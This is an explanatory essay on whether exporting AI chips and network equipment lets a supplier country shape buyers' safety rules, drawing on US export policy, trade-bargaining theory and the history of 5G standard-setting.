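# Does supplying hardware give a country influence over safety norms abroad?

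## What would it mean for a hardware supplier to shape another country's rules?

Countries that sell sensitive equipment abroad, such as nuclear reactors or telephone networks, have often expected buyers to follow their rules as well. Since 2025 the United States has based part of its artificial intelligence (AI) policy on that expectation. American companies design most AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The US government wants other countries to buy those chips, run American software on them and adopt American ways of governing the technology. A country that depends on a supplier has reasons to listen to it, but it is much less clear whether the country will also adopt the supplier's safety norms, meaning rules or settled practices that aim to prevent serious harm from a technology.

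*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, aims to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards" around the world and to turn the current American lead into "an enduring global alliance". It proposes offering the full stack of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join, and argues that buyers will go to rivals if the United States fails to meet the demand. President Trump signed an executive order the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), with the broader stated aim of worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models".

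Standards appear in the order's statement of purpose but not in its list of what exporters must supply, which covers hardware, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. The order does give the Secretary of State one task concerning other countries' rules, which is to help partners create "pro-innovation" regulation under which American systems can spread. That is an attempt to shape buyers' rules, but its goal is easier deployment, and Washington could fully achieve it without any buyer adopting a safety norm.

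The export program is already running. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration reported 78 applications from groups of companies in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce picked 33 of these groups in November, and US diplomats will offer their packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current official term for AI.) The same month, a deal described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) made it possible for tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips to go to Qatar.

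### Three export strategies

The United States has not always wanted to sell hardware this freely. For *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and academics for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and sorted their views into three strategies. He calls the groupings crude, and governments mix them, but each implies a different way that rules would spread.

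Supporters of control want to keep the best chips, and the weights of the strongest models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), within a small group of close allies. This strategy doesn't require anyone abroad to adopt new rules, because the dangerous technology stays within the supplier's reach and under its own rules. Part of their argument is that safety would suffer if three or four countries raced at the frontier instead of two, because each would have less room for testing and guardrails.

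Supporters of diffusion want to sell widely and fast. They expect early customers to stay because switching is expensive, and they expect values to come with the product. Winter-Levy quotes Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the 2025 export order, as saying that information technologies are "embedded with cultural, political and philosophical values".

A supplier uses leverage when it attaches conditions to a sale. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed doing this through export licences, which are government permissions to send controlled products abroad. Under their proposal, a country that wanted American chips might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, set up a national AI safety institute or keep a register of its chips. Other advocates of leverage would ask for different things, such as distance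 from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, votes at the UN or access to military bases. A government that uses its bargaining power to get bases presumably has less left to get incident reports.

The Action Plan is mostly an example of diffusion. The think tank CNAS (2025) described it as a turn away from the Biden administration's reliance on restriction. That administration had come closest to a general system of leverage in January 2025, with a rule confusingly named the AI Diffusion Framework. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explained that most countries would have faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Foreign companies could have obtained many more if they made verifiable security commitments and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the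 part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, withdrew the framework in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that nobody had ever enforced it. The framework therefore produced no evidence about whether buyers would have kept their commitments.

### Who designs, makes and licenses the chips

*AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the large majority of compute, the computing power available for training or running AI models. All of these companies except Huawei are American. The estimates are uncertain because companies do not consistently disclose sales, and the top of the plausible range for a typical figure is about twice the bottom.

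Nvidia designs its AI chips, but TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. The online guide The Machine Behind AI lists TSMC as the maker of Google's and Microsoft's AI chips too. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also have key roles in the supply chain, so "American" hardware depends on several governments. The United States nevertheless claims the right to license many chips that never enter the country, because American technology went into them, and its controls cover resale as well as the first shipment. Under a BIS rule of November 2026, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the passing of chips to people or places the licence does not allow. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

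Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google held the most, mainly in chips of its own design. This matters for influence because foreign customers often rent time on machines that American companies own, and an owner can monitor use and cut off access in ways that a seller cannot.

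Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier, but so far it is a weak one outside China. Epoch AI (2026) has no evidence of significant sales abroad, so it assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. That could change quickly, because Epoch AI estimates that the capacity the market adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

### Four channels

Suppose country A sells equipment to country B. A's rules could reach B in at least four ways, each of which starts by changing something different.

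A could write the technical standard, the specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. Companies, experts or governments agree on these standards in bodies such as 3GPP for mobile networks, the IETF for internet protocols, and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If one of A's companies persuades such a body to adopt its method of encrypting traffic between servers, a hospital in B that buys compliant servers gets that method whether the servers come from A or elsewhere. A's influence then comes from the standard, and A need not have sold any servers.

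A could also build a function into the product. For example, A's routers might record every connection for ninety days, with no way for the owner to turn the recording off. Police in B could then ask for records that did not exist before, even though B's parliament has passed no new law. B's lawmakers might regulate the records, ban them or never think about them.

The Action Plan's supporters often have this channel in mind when they compare AI with 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has attributed Huawei's success abroad to the West's failure to put together an attractive export package. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, disputes the comparison because a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must use Huawei's 5G software, while an AI chip can run anyone's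 models. Of 103 models that Chinese developers produced in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, and using that hardware did not lead the developers to adopt American models or rules. Ball has conceded that the United States could subsidise data centers abroad and then find them running Chinese models. He proposes that American model developers run services in those data centers, which would mean staying involved after the sale.

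In the third channel, A attaches conditions. Suppose A licenses ten thousand AI chips to B's state telephone company, provided that the company tests every large model before release and sends A the results. This requirement is a usage condition, a term that limits what the buyer may do with the product or whom it may serve. The company changes its conduct, at least while A checks and the company wants the next shipment, but B's law need not change.

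Finally, B could copy A without anyone demanding it. For example, B's regulators might train on A's systems, get used to A's manuals, and later write a law that borrows whole clauses from A's. Diffusion relies heavily on this channel, which would change B's own rules most deeply. But dependence on a foreign supplier can also give a country a reason to leave. France put its government Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, and years of argument followed over whether the US government could access the data. France eventually switched to a domestic vendor, as Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) recounts.

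A supplier's market share, its power over standards and its power over laws each need separate evidence, but people often treat a large market share as evidence of power over standards, and power over standards as evidence of power over laws.

### Which rules?

The word "standards" is ambiguous here because it can refer to compatibility standards or safety norms. A compatibility standard is an agreement on how products work together. It lets a phone from Korea work on a network in Kenya, even if the two governments treat the calls in opposite ways. A safety norm is meant to limit harm. The two can overlap, since a compatibility specification may include encryption or a check on who is connecting, but an operator may still be free to leave that protection off. Officials who promise to export American standards could mean either kind.

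Chip policy also confuses security conditions with AI safety requirements. A security condition sets who may hold or use the chips and how well they must be guarded. An AI safety requirement governs how people build, test or use AI systems, for example by requiring a developer to evaluate a model before release. The BIS rule on Southeast Asia and Brazil is a security condition, as are most of the terms in the export program. *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, published by the legal news service Mondaq, lists four grounds for choosing a package: compliance with the program, fit with the order's goals, national security posture, and cybersecurity architecture and standards alignment. None explicitly covers testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

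The proposals that Winter-Levy collected from the leverage camp mix security conditions with safety requirements. A chip register is a security condition, and incident reporting is a safety requirement. Protecting model weights from theft falls somewhere between the two, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. A buyer could meet every security condition by guarding its chips and turning away forbidden customers, and still release a dangerous model that nobody had tested.

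### Three tests

To show that a sale had influence, one must first show that the buyer's rules or conduct changed. A signed pledge is weak evidence of such a change, and a new function in the equipment is no evidence of it. In the hypothetical case of the telephone company, better evidence would be test reports, and preferably a release that the company delayed because of them.

It also matters whether the rules would have changed without the hardware. Just Security applies this test, which it calls additionality, to the export program, asking whether government support changes what happens or goes to deals that would have closed anyway. The first project that Washington promoted under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already bought American technology. The test is harder to apply to rules because countries tend to buy from suppliers whose politics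 they already share, so similar rules after a sale are weak evidence of influence. If B had drafted its model-testing law two years before the chips arrived, A deserves little credit for it. Better evidence would come from comparing B's rules with those of a similar country that bought elsewhere, or with B's own plans before the deal.

The last test is whether the change survives once the buyer has alternatives. Suppose a rival begins selling comparable chips in the fourth year with no conditions, and the telephone company stops testing. Then A had obtained compliance only while it was the sole supplier. If the testing continues, because engineers have come to value it or because parliament has made it law, B has adopted a norm. This test is hard to run for AI chips today, since few buyers can get large numbers of advanced chips from outside the American supply chain, and their good behaviour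 now is little evidence of what they would do with a real choice. The markets Washington most wants to win are the ones where China is a credible alternative, and Just Security points out that governments there also most want to hedge between the two.

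## When does selling a product give the seller power over the buyer's rules?

A buyer has to accept more of a seller's conditions when it has no good alternative. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours in mind. He argued that trade gives a country influence over a partner that would be hurt by losing the trade or having to replace it. Adam Smith had also seen that trade could make a country politically dependent, but he expected free trade to solve this by spreading commerce across "a great number of small channels", so that a country could withstand the loss of any one. Hirschman thought that power imbalances would persist even under free trade.

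Hirschman's theory depends on one side having more to lose than the other. If a break in trade would hurt both equally, neither can threaten the other much. The abstract of his *Beyond asymmetry* (published online in 2009), a critical look back at his own work, describes the book's subject as the asymmetries between trading countries and how a government might manipulate them.

Counting imports can be a misleading way to measure dependence. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) points out that within a network of suppliers, dependence need not coincide with risk. If a country buys 90% of its office computers from a neighbour it could replace within a month, and only a few specialised chips from a company that nobody else can match, the chip company has more power over it.

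### A worked example

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, express Hirschman's idea as a "participation constraint": a buyer will agree to a demand only if agreeing leaves it no worse off than refusing. In its simplest form, the buyer accepts when

V − C ≥ A

V is the value of the supplier's chips to the buyer, minus their price. C is what the buyer loses by meeting the condition. A is the value of the buyer's outside option, its best alternative if it refuses the supplier's terms.

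As an invented example, suppose buying from the supplier is worth V = $10 billion to the buyer and its best alternative is worth A = $7 billion. The buyer will accept any condition that costs it up to $3 billion. If a condition costs $4 billion, agreeing would leave the buyer with only $6 billion, so it takes the alternative. If a rival then improves its chips and A rises to $9 billion, the most the supplier can ask for falls to $1 billion, although its own chips are as good as before.

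In both cases, the buyer purchases everything from the same supplier as long as the supplier keeps its demands under the limit. The supplier's market share is 100% in each case, but its power differs by a factor of three. A large market share is therefore poor evidence of influence over rules.

A government can raise the limit by improving its offer or by making refusal worse. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across unrelated economic relationships. If refusing the chip terms would also cost the buyer 1 in lost trade elsewhere, A drops from 7 to 6 and the limit rises to 4. But all demands count toward the same limit. Suppose A is 7, so the limit is 3, and Washington first asks the buyer to drop Huawei, at a cost of 2. It could then ask for AI safety testing only if the testing cost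 no more than 1.

C is a net cost, so it shrinks if the buyer benefits from the condition. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) draws on the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who pointed out that a dominant state can make everyone better off while choosing the arrangement closest to its own preferences. For example, if AI incident reports cost the buyer 0.6 to produce and are worth 0.5 to its own regulators, C is 0.1. Safety requirements that buyers partly want anyway are therefore the easiest to attach to a sale.

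### After the chips arrive

The limit of 3 holds only while the supplier still has the chips. After delivery, the supplier can withhold only what it has yet to provide, such as repairs, software updates and later shipments. Suppose these are worth 1 to the buyer. A buyer that promised to meet a condition that lowers its payoff by 3 would end up with 7 if it kept its promise and 9 if it broke it.

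The supplier can reduce this problem by shipping in stages. If it sends the order in four batches, each worth 0.75 more to the buyer than the rival's equivalent, it can require up to 0.75 worth of compliance before it releases each batch. It loses this leverage once it releases the last batch, unless the buyer wants something more. Renting works even better for the supplier because the buyer never receives the hardware.

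AI chips lose value as better ones appear, so many buyers will return for new ones. The supplier can then ask for no more than the difference in value between its new chips and the rival's. If the supplier's are worth 12 and the rival's are worth 11, it can ask for at most 1, even though both sellers' chips have improved.

The cost of meeting the condition can also fall by then. A telephone company that agreed to test its AI models may have already spent most of the money on hiring engineers and building a laboratory. If continuing costs only 0.5, the company will accept the same condition at renewal, even with the lower limit. Temporary power can therefore have a lasting effect on the buyer's conduct when a condition is expensive to start and cheap to continue. A condition that costs the same every year, such as turning away profitable customers, is more likely to lapse.

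### Who is bargaining for the seller?

So far this section has treated the seller as a single actor, but in practice a company makes the sale and a government sets the condition. Both draw on the same surplus of 3. If the company raises its price by 2, V falls from 10 to 8, and the government can ask only for conditions that leave the buyer worse off by at most 1. A company that cared only about profit would raise its price by the full 3.

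Nobody knows A exactly, so a government that asks for 2.9 may misjudge the rival's chips and cause the deal to fail. The company also has more to lose if that happens, because it loses the sale while the government loses its condition. The company therefore has good reason to lobby for conditions far below the limit. Clayton and colleagues expect geoeconomic policies in general to attract intense lobbying, and argue that policy design should take this into account.

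The effect of having several supplier governments depends on what each one controls. If a second country sells the buyer chips worth 9.5 and attaches no conditions, the buyer's outside option rises to 9.5 and the first country can ask for only 0.5. The two countries would have to agree on their terms to get more.

Suppose instead that both countries make parts that every chip needs, so either can block the sale. If each adds a condition costing the buyer 2, the total is 4, and the buyer rejects a deal it would have accepted with either condition alone. Advanced chips are closer to this second case because their supply chain runs through several countries. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print these chips. As Clayton and colleagues note, threatening to withhold the machines from China works only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

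### The power to watch and to cut off

Hirschman mainly studied trade between pairs of countries. *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is about networks, which tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers benefit from joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

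Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In the 1990s SWIFT refused to give the authorities its records, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get them. SWIFT found it especially hard to resist because it kept a copy in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Ending that ban became one of Iran's main aims in the negotiations over its nuclear program.

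Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs the right laws and agencies to use a hub it controls. The United States had both for finance. For the internet, it had strong surveillance powers, which it used to collect large amounts of data from American technology companies, but it had few legal tools for ordering those companies to cut others off. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests. The EU had authority over SWIFT but lacked an agency like the Treasury's sanctions office, so it acted only when its members agreed.

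SWIFT also shows that when supplier governments disagree, the stronger one may not need the other's consent. Farrell and Newman write that the United States might have struggled to act alone against united European opposition in 2012. But after Washington left the Iran deal in 2018 and threatened sanctions, SWIFT cut off key Iranian banks even though the EU resisted new restrictions. Overriding the other government may hurt the stronger one later if the other starts building an alternative.

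An AI chip in a buyer's own data center is a weaker source of power than SWIFT, because information about the chip's use doesn't ordinarily pass through the supplier's country. Rented compute is much more like the hubs Farrell and Newman describe, which they say include cloud companies. A government that wants to know whether foreign developers test their models could learn more from cloud companies under its jurisdiction than from the makers of exported chips, though it would need a law that lets it request the information.

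### Why large buyers can export their rules

In the best-known theory of how one country's rules spread through trade, buyers hold the power. The legal scholar Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU sets rules for much of the world without asking for anyone's cooperation. She gives five conditions for this in a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014).

The market must be large compared with the seller's other markets, and its regulators must have the expertise and legal power to keep out products that break the rules. The government must also prefer strict rules, because a product that meets the strictest standard can usually be sold under looser ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers in Europe. A bank facing a tax on trades, by contrast, could shift its trading elsewhere. Finally, the seller must find it impractical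 or too expensive to make different versions for different markets. If all five conditions hold, companies follow the European rule everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto Brussels Effect. Some then lobby their own governments to adopt the rule, so that local competitors bear the same costs. She calls the resulting change in law the de jure effect.

The bargaining example explains this if the roles are reversed. V is the value to the seller of reaching the EU's 500 million consumers, C is the cost of meeting EU rules, and A is what the seller could earn elsewhere. Few companies can replace the European market, so most comply. Bradford's own exception also fits. EU rules on recycling cars changed the practices of Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost none there.

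An importing government can stop a product at its own border and punish a seller that breaks the rules, but an exporting government has no such authority over a foreign buyer and has to offer something or threaten to withhold it. Bradford's third condition, that the rules be strict, is a further problem for Washington, whose export program promotes "pro-innovation" regulation. Loose rules don't spread this way because a company that already meets a strict rule doesn't have to change anything to meet a loose one.

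Sources disagree about how voluntary this is. Bradford says that companies usually comply reluctantly but are not coerced, since they can choose to give up the European market. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critique from a Washington think tank, counts conditions on market access as a form of coercion. It cites a study that found strong signs that privacy rules outside Europe became more European as governments sought continued market access and political favour. This suggests that the governments changed their laws to protect their trade, not because they had come to share Europe's view of privacy.

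Some scholars have proposed a "Beijing Effect", in which Chinese suppliers spread rules to their buyers, and its main test is the history of Huawei's networks. Under Bradford's theory, the United States may have more power over AI chips as a buyer than as a seller. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a US rule on the design of chips sold at home could reach foreign buyers if manufacturers made only one version. But Nvidia has designed slower chips for China to meet American export limits, so it can make separate versions when it has to.

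### Refusing a sale and changing a norm

A supplier can refuse a sale on its own, but to change a safety norm it needs regulators, managers and engineers in another country to behave differently and keep doing so when nobody is checking. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) models influence as passing through the target country's internal politics, along a path that can change once the target reacts. It also discusses the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that full compliance almost never happens, so economic pressure should be judged against the alternatives.

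Clayton and colleagues describe how, during the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withdraw its support for the British currency, and Britain agreed to pull its troops out of the canal zone. The United States got the action it wanted without having to change British views about the use of force. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the power that comes from a position in a network as a bargaining advantage, which also fits Suez. Clayton and colleagues distinguish this kind of power from "structural power", which means setting the rules under which everyone acts. Structural power might change norms, but a supplier doesn't gain it just by being able to refuse a sale.

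Whether refusing a sale achieves the supplier's aim also depends on what that aim is. If the supplier wants to keep chips away from a dangerous user, refusal works, at least until the user finds another source. If it wants the buyer to test its own AI models, refusal fails, because in the example the buyer gets chips worth 7 from a rival and does no testing. A supplier that cares about the buyer's safety practices therefore has a reason to back down, and the buyer knows it.

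### How using the power weakens it

Buyers also defend themselves before anyone threatens them. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), governments that expect a dominant country to exploit their dependence subsidise domestic alternatives or restrict the dominant country's products. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts its ties completely, and all of them end up worse off than if there were neither coercion nor defences against it.

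Small alternatives can matter a lot because a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches total control. The authors say that controlling 95% of an input gives a supplier much more power than controlling 85%, since the extra 10% can give a medium-sized country a workable way to resist. If the same holds for AI chips, a Chinese supplier could weaken American conditions without matching Nvidia's sales, as long as it was a believable second choice for the buyer that Washington is trying to influence.

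Farrell and Newman saw early signs that countries threatened with being cut off would look for alternatives. After the United States initially cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government appeared to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Russia responded to threats over SWIFT by looking for other payment systems. They thought allies in Western Europe posed the greater danger to American power, since those countries control important hubs or could plausibly build new ones. These cases don't show how buyers have reacted to conditions on AI chips.

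Clayton and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that threats to stop buying or selling push companies to move production home in advance, and that offers of aid have a weaker effect because refusing them leaves the recipient no worse off. A supplier might therefore do better to offer extra chips for good safety practices than to threaten to cut off existing supplies.

A supplier can also gain by limiting its own demands. Suppose the buyer with V = 10 and A = 7 can spend 1.5 now to raise its outside option to 9. If it expects the supplier to demand the full 3 later, it will spend the money, because that limits the demand to 1 and leaves the buyer with 7.5 instead of 7. If the supplier can instead make a binding promise never to ask for more than 2, the buyer keeps 8 without spending anything, and the supplier gets a condition worth 2 instead of 1. Clayton and colleagues interpret the international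 institutions of the liberal order partly as limits of this kind, which a dominant country accepts because they keep others in its network.

But the promise has to be believable. Washington issued the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025. That May, just before the main requirements were due to take effect, it announced that it would rescind the framework. A buyer deciding whether to pay for an alternative has little reason to assume that today's terms will last as long as its data center.

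## Do the biggest sellers of network equipment write the technical standards?

A condition in a sales contract binds one buyer, and only while the seller still has something to withhold. A technical standard also affects the customers of rival sellers and can stay in use for decades. If selling the most equipment let a company write the standards, its home government could spread rules without bargaining with each buyer.

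Mobile networks are a good place to test this because few companies supply them. Shabeer (2026) reported in *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE* that in the first half of 2026, five companies made 96% of global sales of radio access equipment, the antennas and base stations that phones connect to. Huawei sold the most, followed by Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland, ZTE of China and Samsung of South Korea.

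### How a proposal becomes part of 5G

3GPP is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations. A company joins through one of them, such as ETSI in Europe or CCSA in China, and sends engineers to specialised working groups. One designs the radio signal, for example, and another works on security.

Work on a new topic needs the support of four members, according to ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021). Companies then submit written contributions, which may propose a design, present test results or suggest a change to the draft. The engineers debate these, often over many meetings, combining some and dropping others until the group reaches consensus. The chair decides when that has happened and can also call a vote, though this is rare for technical questions. The regional organisations then adopt the specification as an official standard, according to IEEE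 ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023), and the ITU approved 3GPP's 5G radio technology as one of its own recommendations.

Market share has no formal role in setting standards. A company keeps its vote by attending meetings, however much it sells. But a company with large revenues can pay more engineers to attend and write proposals, and its customers may support those proposals. ITIF thought a company attracted by Huawei's prices might support Huawei's.

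A company can also gain votes by registering subsidiaries with several regional organisations. *Securing Western Leadership in Global 5G Standards and Patents* (Moeller, Vencill and colleagues, 2021), a study from the American nonprofit MITRE, lists this among China's tactics. American companies also do this, and in Europe they do it more than Chinese companies. ITIF counted 40 American members registered through ETSI and 10 Chinese ones.

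Buyers may have as much power as sellers. An opinion piece on CircleID (2018) argued that Nokia and Ericsson did not dare oppose China's three big operators, which were their largest customers and together had over a billion 4G subscribers. If that is right, some of China's influence in 3GPP comes from what it buys.

The wording of a specification matters for safety. Moeller and colleagues accuse Chinese companies of writing "shall" into proposals where "should" would have left competitors a choice. But even "shall" may apply only to the equipment. For example, 5G phones and base stations must be able to encrypt users' data, though an operator may leave the encryption off.

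### Engineers at the IETF, governments at the ITU

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, where most of the discussion takes place, and participants are supposed to speak as engineers, not for their employers. The chair looks for "rough consensus" instead of holding a formal vote, which means the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. Area directors appoint the chairs, and a committee drawn at random from volunteers picks the directors, according to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), an academic study of how standards bodies choose their leaders.

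Sales can still matter at the IETF because employers pay for most participants' time. Cisco, a leading maker of internet routers, has remained among the companies with the most attendees and chairs. Participants have sometimes accused chairs of favouring their employer's solution, but according to the study, the IETF's appeal bodies found no evidence of a conflict of interest in those cases.

Governments have the most formal power at the ITU, although companies can join and do much of the drafting. Most of its standards, which it calls recommendations, pass automatically if no member comments within a set period. They are voluntary unless a government writes them into its own rules. When governments vote, each has one vote, so a supplier's home government could seek support from countries that depend on that supplier's equipment. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* warns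 that equal voting makes a body of this kind "extremely prone to lobbying". Chinese companies tend to prefer the ITU, while Western companies focus more on 3GPP and the IETF.

### Counting contributions

The companies that sell network equipment also tend to write the standards for it. From 2016 to October 2023, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE submitted 54% of the written contributions to 3GPP, which sets the 5G standards, according to PYMNTS (2024). Five of them are the leading sellers of radio equipment, and Qualcomm is an American designer of phone chips. RCR Wireless reported that ABI Research found network equipment makers to be much more active in 3GPP than phone makers, chip companies or operators.

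Huawei contributes the most to 5G standards, with 43,753 contributions in IEEE ComSoc's table of ABI data. The working groups approved 15,266 of them, or 35%. Ericsson had 36,375 contributions and an approval rate of 32%. In 2019 data that ITIF used, Ericsson had the higher approval rate, at 34% to Huawei's 30%. Moeller and colleagues had also found a lower approval rate for Huawei than for its main competitors, and they described its strategy as one of volume. The 2019 and later figures come from different research firms, so the change may be partly a difference in counting, but the later data don't support the idea that Huawei makes up for weak proposals by submitting more of them.

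Counts of approved contributions are a rough measure of influence. Qualcomm's *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the “approved” kind — does not measure 5G leadership* (2022) points out that working groups refine ideas gradually rather than simply accepting or rejecting each document. A paper that changed everyone's mind may therefore add less to a company's count than a small edit. Qualcomm has an interest in this argument, since it does better on patent value than on number of contributions.

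In *How China's Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (2020), ITIF divided the counts for each of the four largest equipment makers by that company's share of their combined sales. Nokia, for example, had 1,683 5G patents and 24% of the four companies' wireless sales, which gave it a score of 7,013. For approved contributions to 5G, Ericsson scored 24,495, Nokia 15,850, Huawei 14,280 and ZTE 7,920. The gap was proportionally wider for standard-essential patents, which anyone who builds to a standard must license. Counting only those granted in the United States and the EU, Ericsson scored 78, Nokia 66, Huawei 14 and ZTE 8.

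ITIF wanted to know whether Chinese subsidies had moved sales from more innovative companies to less innovative ones, and the adjusted scores suit that question. They are less useful for measuring influence over the standard. Suppose one company has 40% of sales and 4,000 accepted contributions, and another has 10% and 2,000. The first scores 10,000 and the second 20,000, although the first wrote twice as much of the standard. The scores do show that contributions don't rise in proportion to sales.

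ITIF's 2021 paper reached a similar result. It compared Huawei's 31% share of the equipment market with its 22.9% "approval rate", which appears to be Huawei's share of all approved contributions. If so, Huawei had less weight in 3GPP than its market share would suggest.

### Patents and leadership posts

Moeller and colleagues combined data on staff, contributions and patents, and disputed the claim that China dominates 5G standards. They found 3GPP "fairly resistant to country and company influence", but accepted that companies that take part more get more of their contributions approved. They also used the technology analyst Richard Windsor's comparison of 5G to an airliner, in which Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia own the engines and wings, while Huawei's patents are closer to seats and drinks carts.

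That comparison looks out of date. LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) ranks Huawei first by number of patents declared essential to 5G and second, behind Qualcomm, by their value, estimated from citations and the number of countries the patents cover. Huawei also ranks first by technical contributions to 3GPP, excluding editorial changes. Companies declare their own patents essential and nobody independently checks the declarations, so the number of patents is a weaker guide than their estimated value.

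Chairs have real power over a working group, and China's share of these posts has grown. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, put the Chinese share of 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs at 17% in 2012, 19% in 2017 and 36% in 2021. After 3GPP's latest elections, companies based in China held 19 of 56 posts, or 34% (3GPP, 2025). Adding Motorola Mobility, which the Chinese company Lenovo owns, would make it 20. By either count, the rapid growth between 2017 and 2021 has stopped.

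Huawei holds only four of the 19 posts. China's three big mobile operators, which buy network equipment but do not sell it, hold eight. 3GPP also tries to keep the chair and vice-chairs of a group from coming from the same company or region, so posts could not follow sales closely even if members wanted them to.

The table below compares these measures with sales. The sales figures come from the research firm Dell'Oro, as reported in *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* (Kizhakedath, 2025). The ranks are for the top five companies on LexisNexis's list.

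| Company | Share of telecom equipment sales, first half of 2025 | Rank by number of declared 5G patents | Rank by value of those patents | Rank by technical contributions | 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 31% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ericsson | 12% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Samsung | 2% | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Qualcomm | not a leading seller | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| LG Electronics | not a leading seller | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

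A company can shape a standard without selling much equipment that uses it. Samsung holds the most standards posts, though its network equipment sales are a fifteenth of Huawei's. LG Electronics is not a significant seller of mobile networks and stopped making phones in 2021, yet only Huawei and Qualcomm have declared more 5G patents.

### GSM spread and China's own standards did not

GSM, the European standard for second-generation mobile phones, is the best example of a standard helping its home companies sell. In 1987 operators from 13 European countries agreed to build GSM networks, and the European Community reserved radio spectrum for them. ITIF argues that Europe required GSM to favour its own producers. American operators could choose among competing systems, including one from Qualcomm, so the US market split among them.

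GSM spread to more than 200 countries. An operator in Africa or Asia could buy GSM equipment from several competing makers, and its customers could use their phones abroad. Ericsson and Nokia became leading suppliers. But Motorola, an American company, owned many of the essential patents and also sold GSM networks, so European companies were not the only ones to benefit from Europe's support for the standard.

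GSM also included a safety feature, the encryption of calls between the phone and the base station. Its designers made two versions of the cipher, one deliberately weaker than the other. Operators in some countries outside Europe adopted the standard but received the weaker cipher, so their calls were less protected than those in Europe.

China developed its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, which *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* describes as part of a policy of reducing dependence on foreign technology. The ITU accepted it as one of several 3G standards in 2000, and in 2009 the Chinese government licensed China Mobile, the world's largest operator by subscribers, to use it. That gave TD-SCDMA a huge home market, but hardly any operators abroad adopted it because they already had a competing 3G standard with a wider choice of phones.

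China's 4G variant, TD-LTE, did better, and operators in India and Japan used it. This was because 3GPP developed it as one mode of the global 4G standard, so the same chips could support both TD-LTE and the version most other countries used. A foreign operator could choose TD-LTE without cutting itself off from everyone else's equipment.

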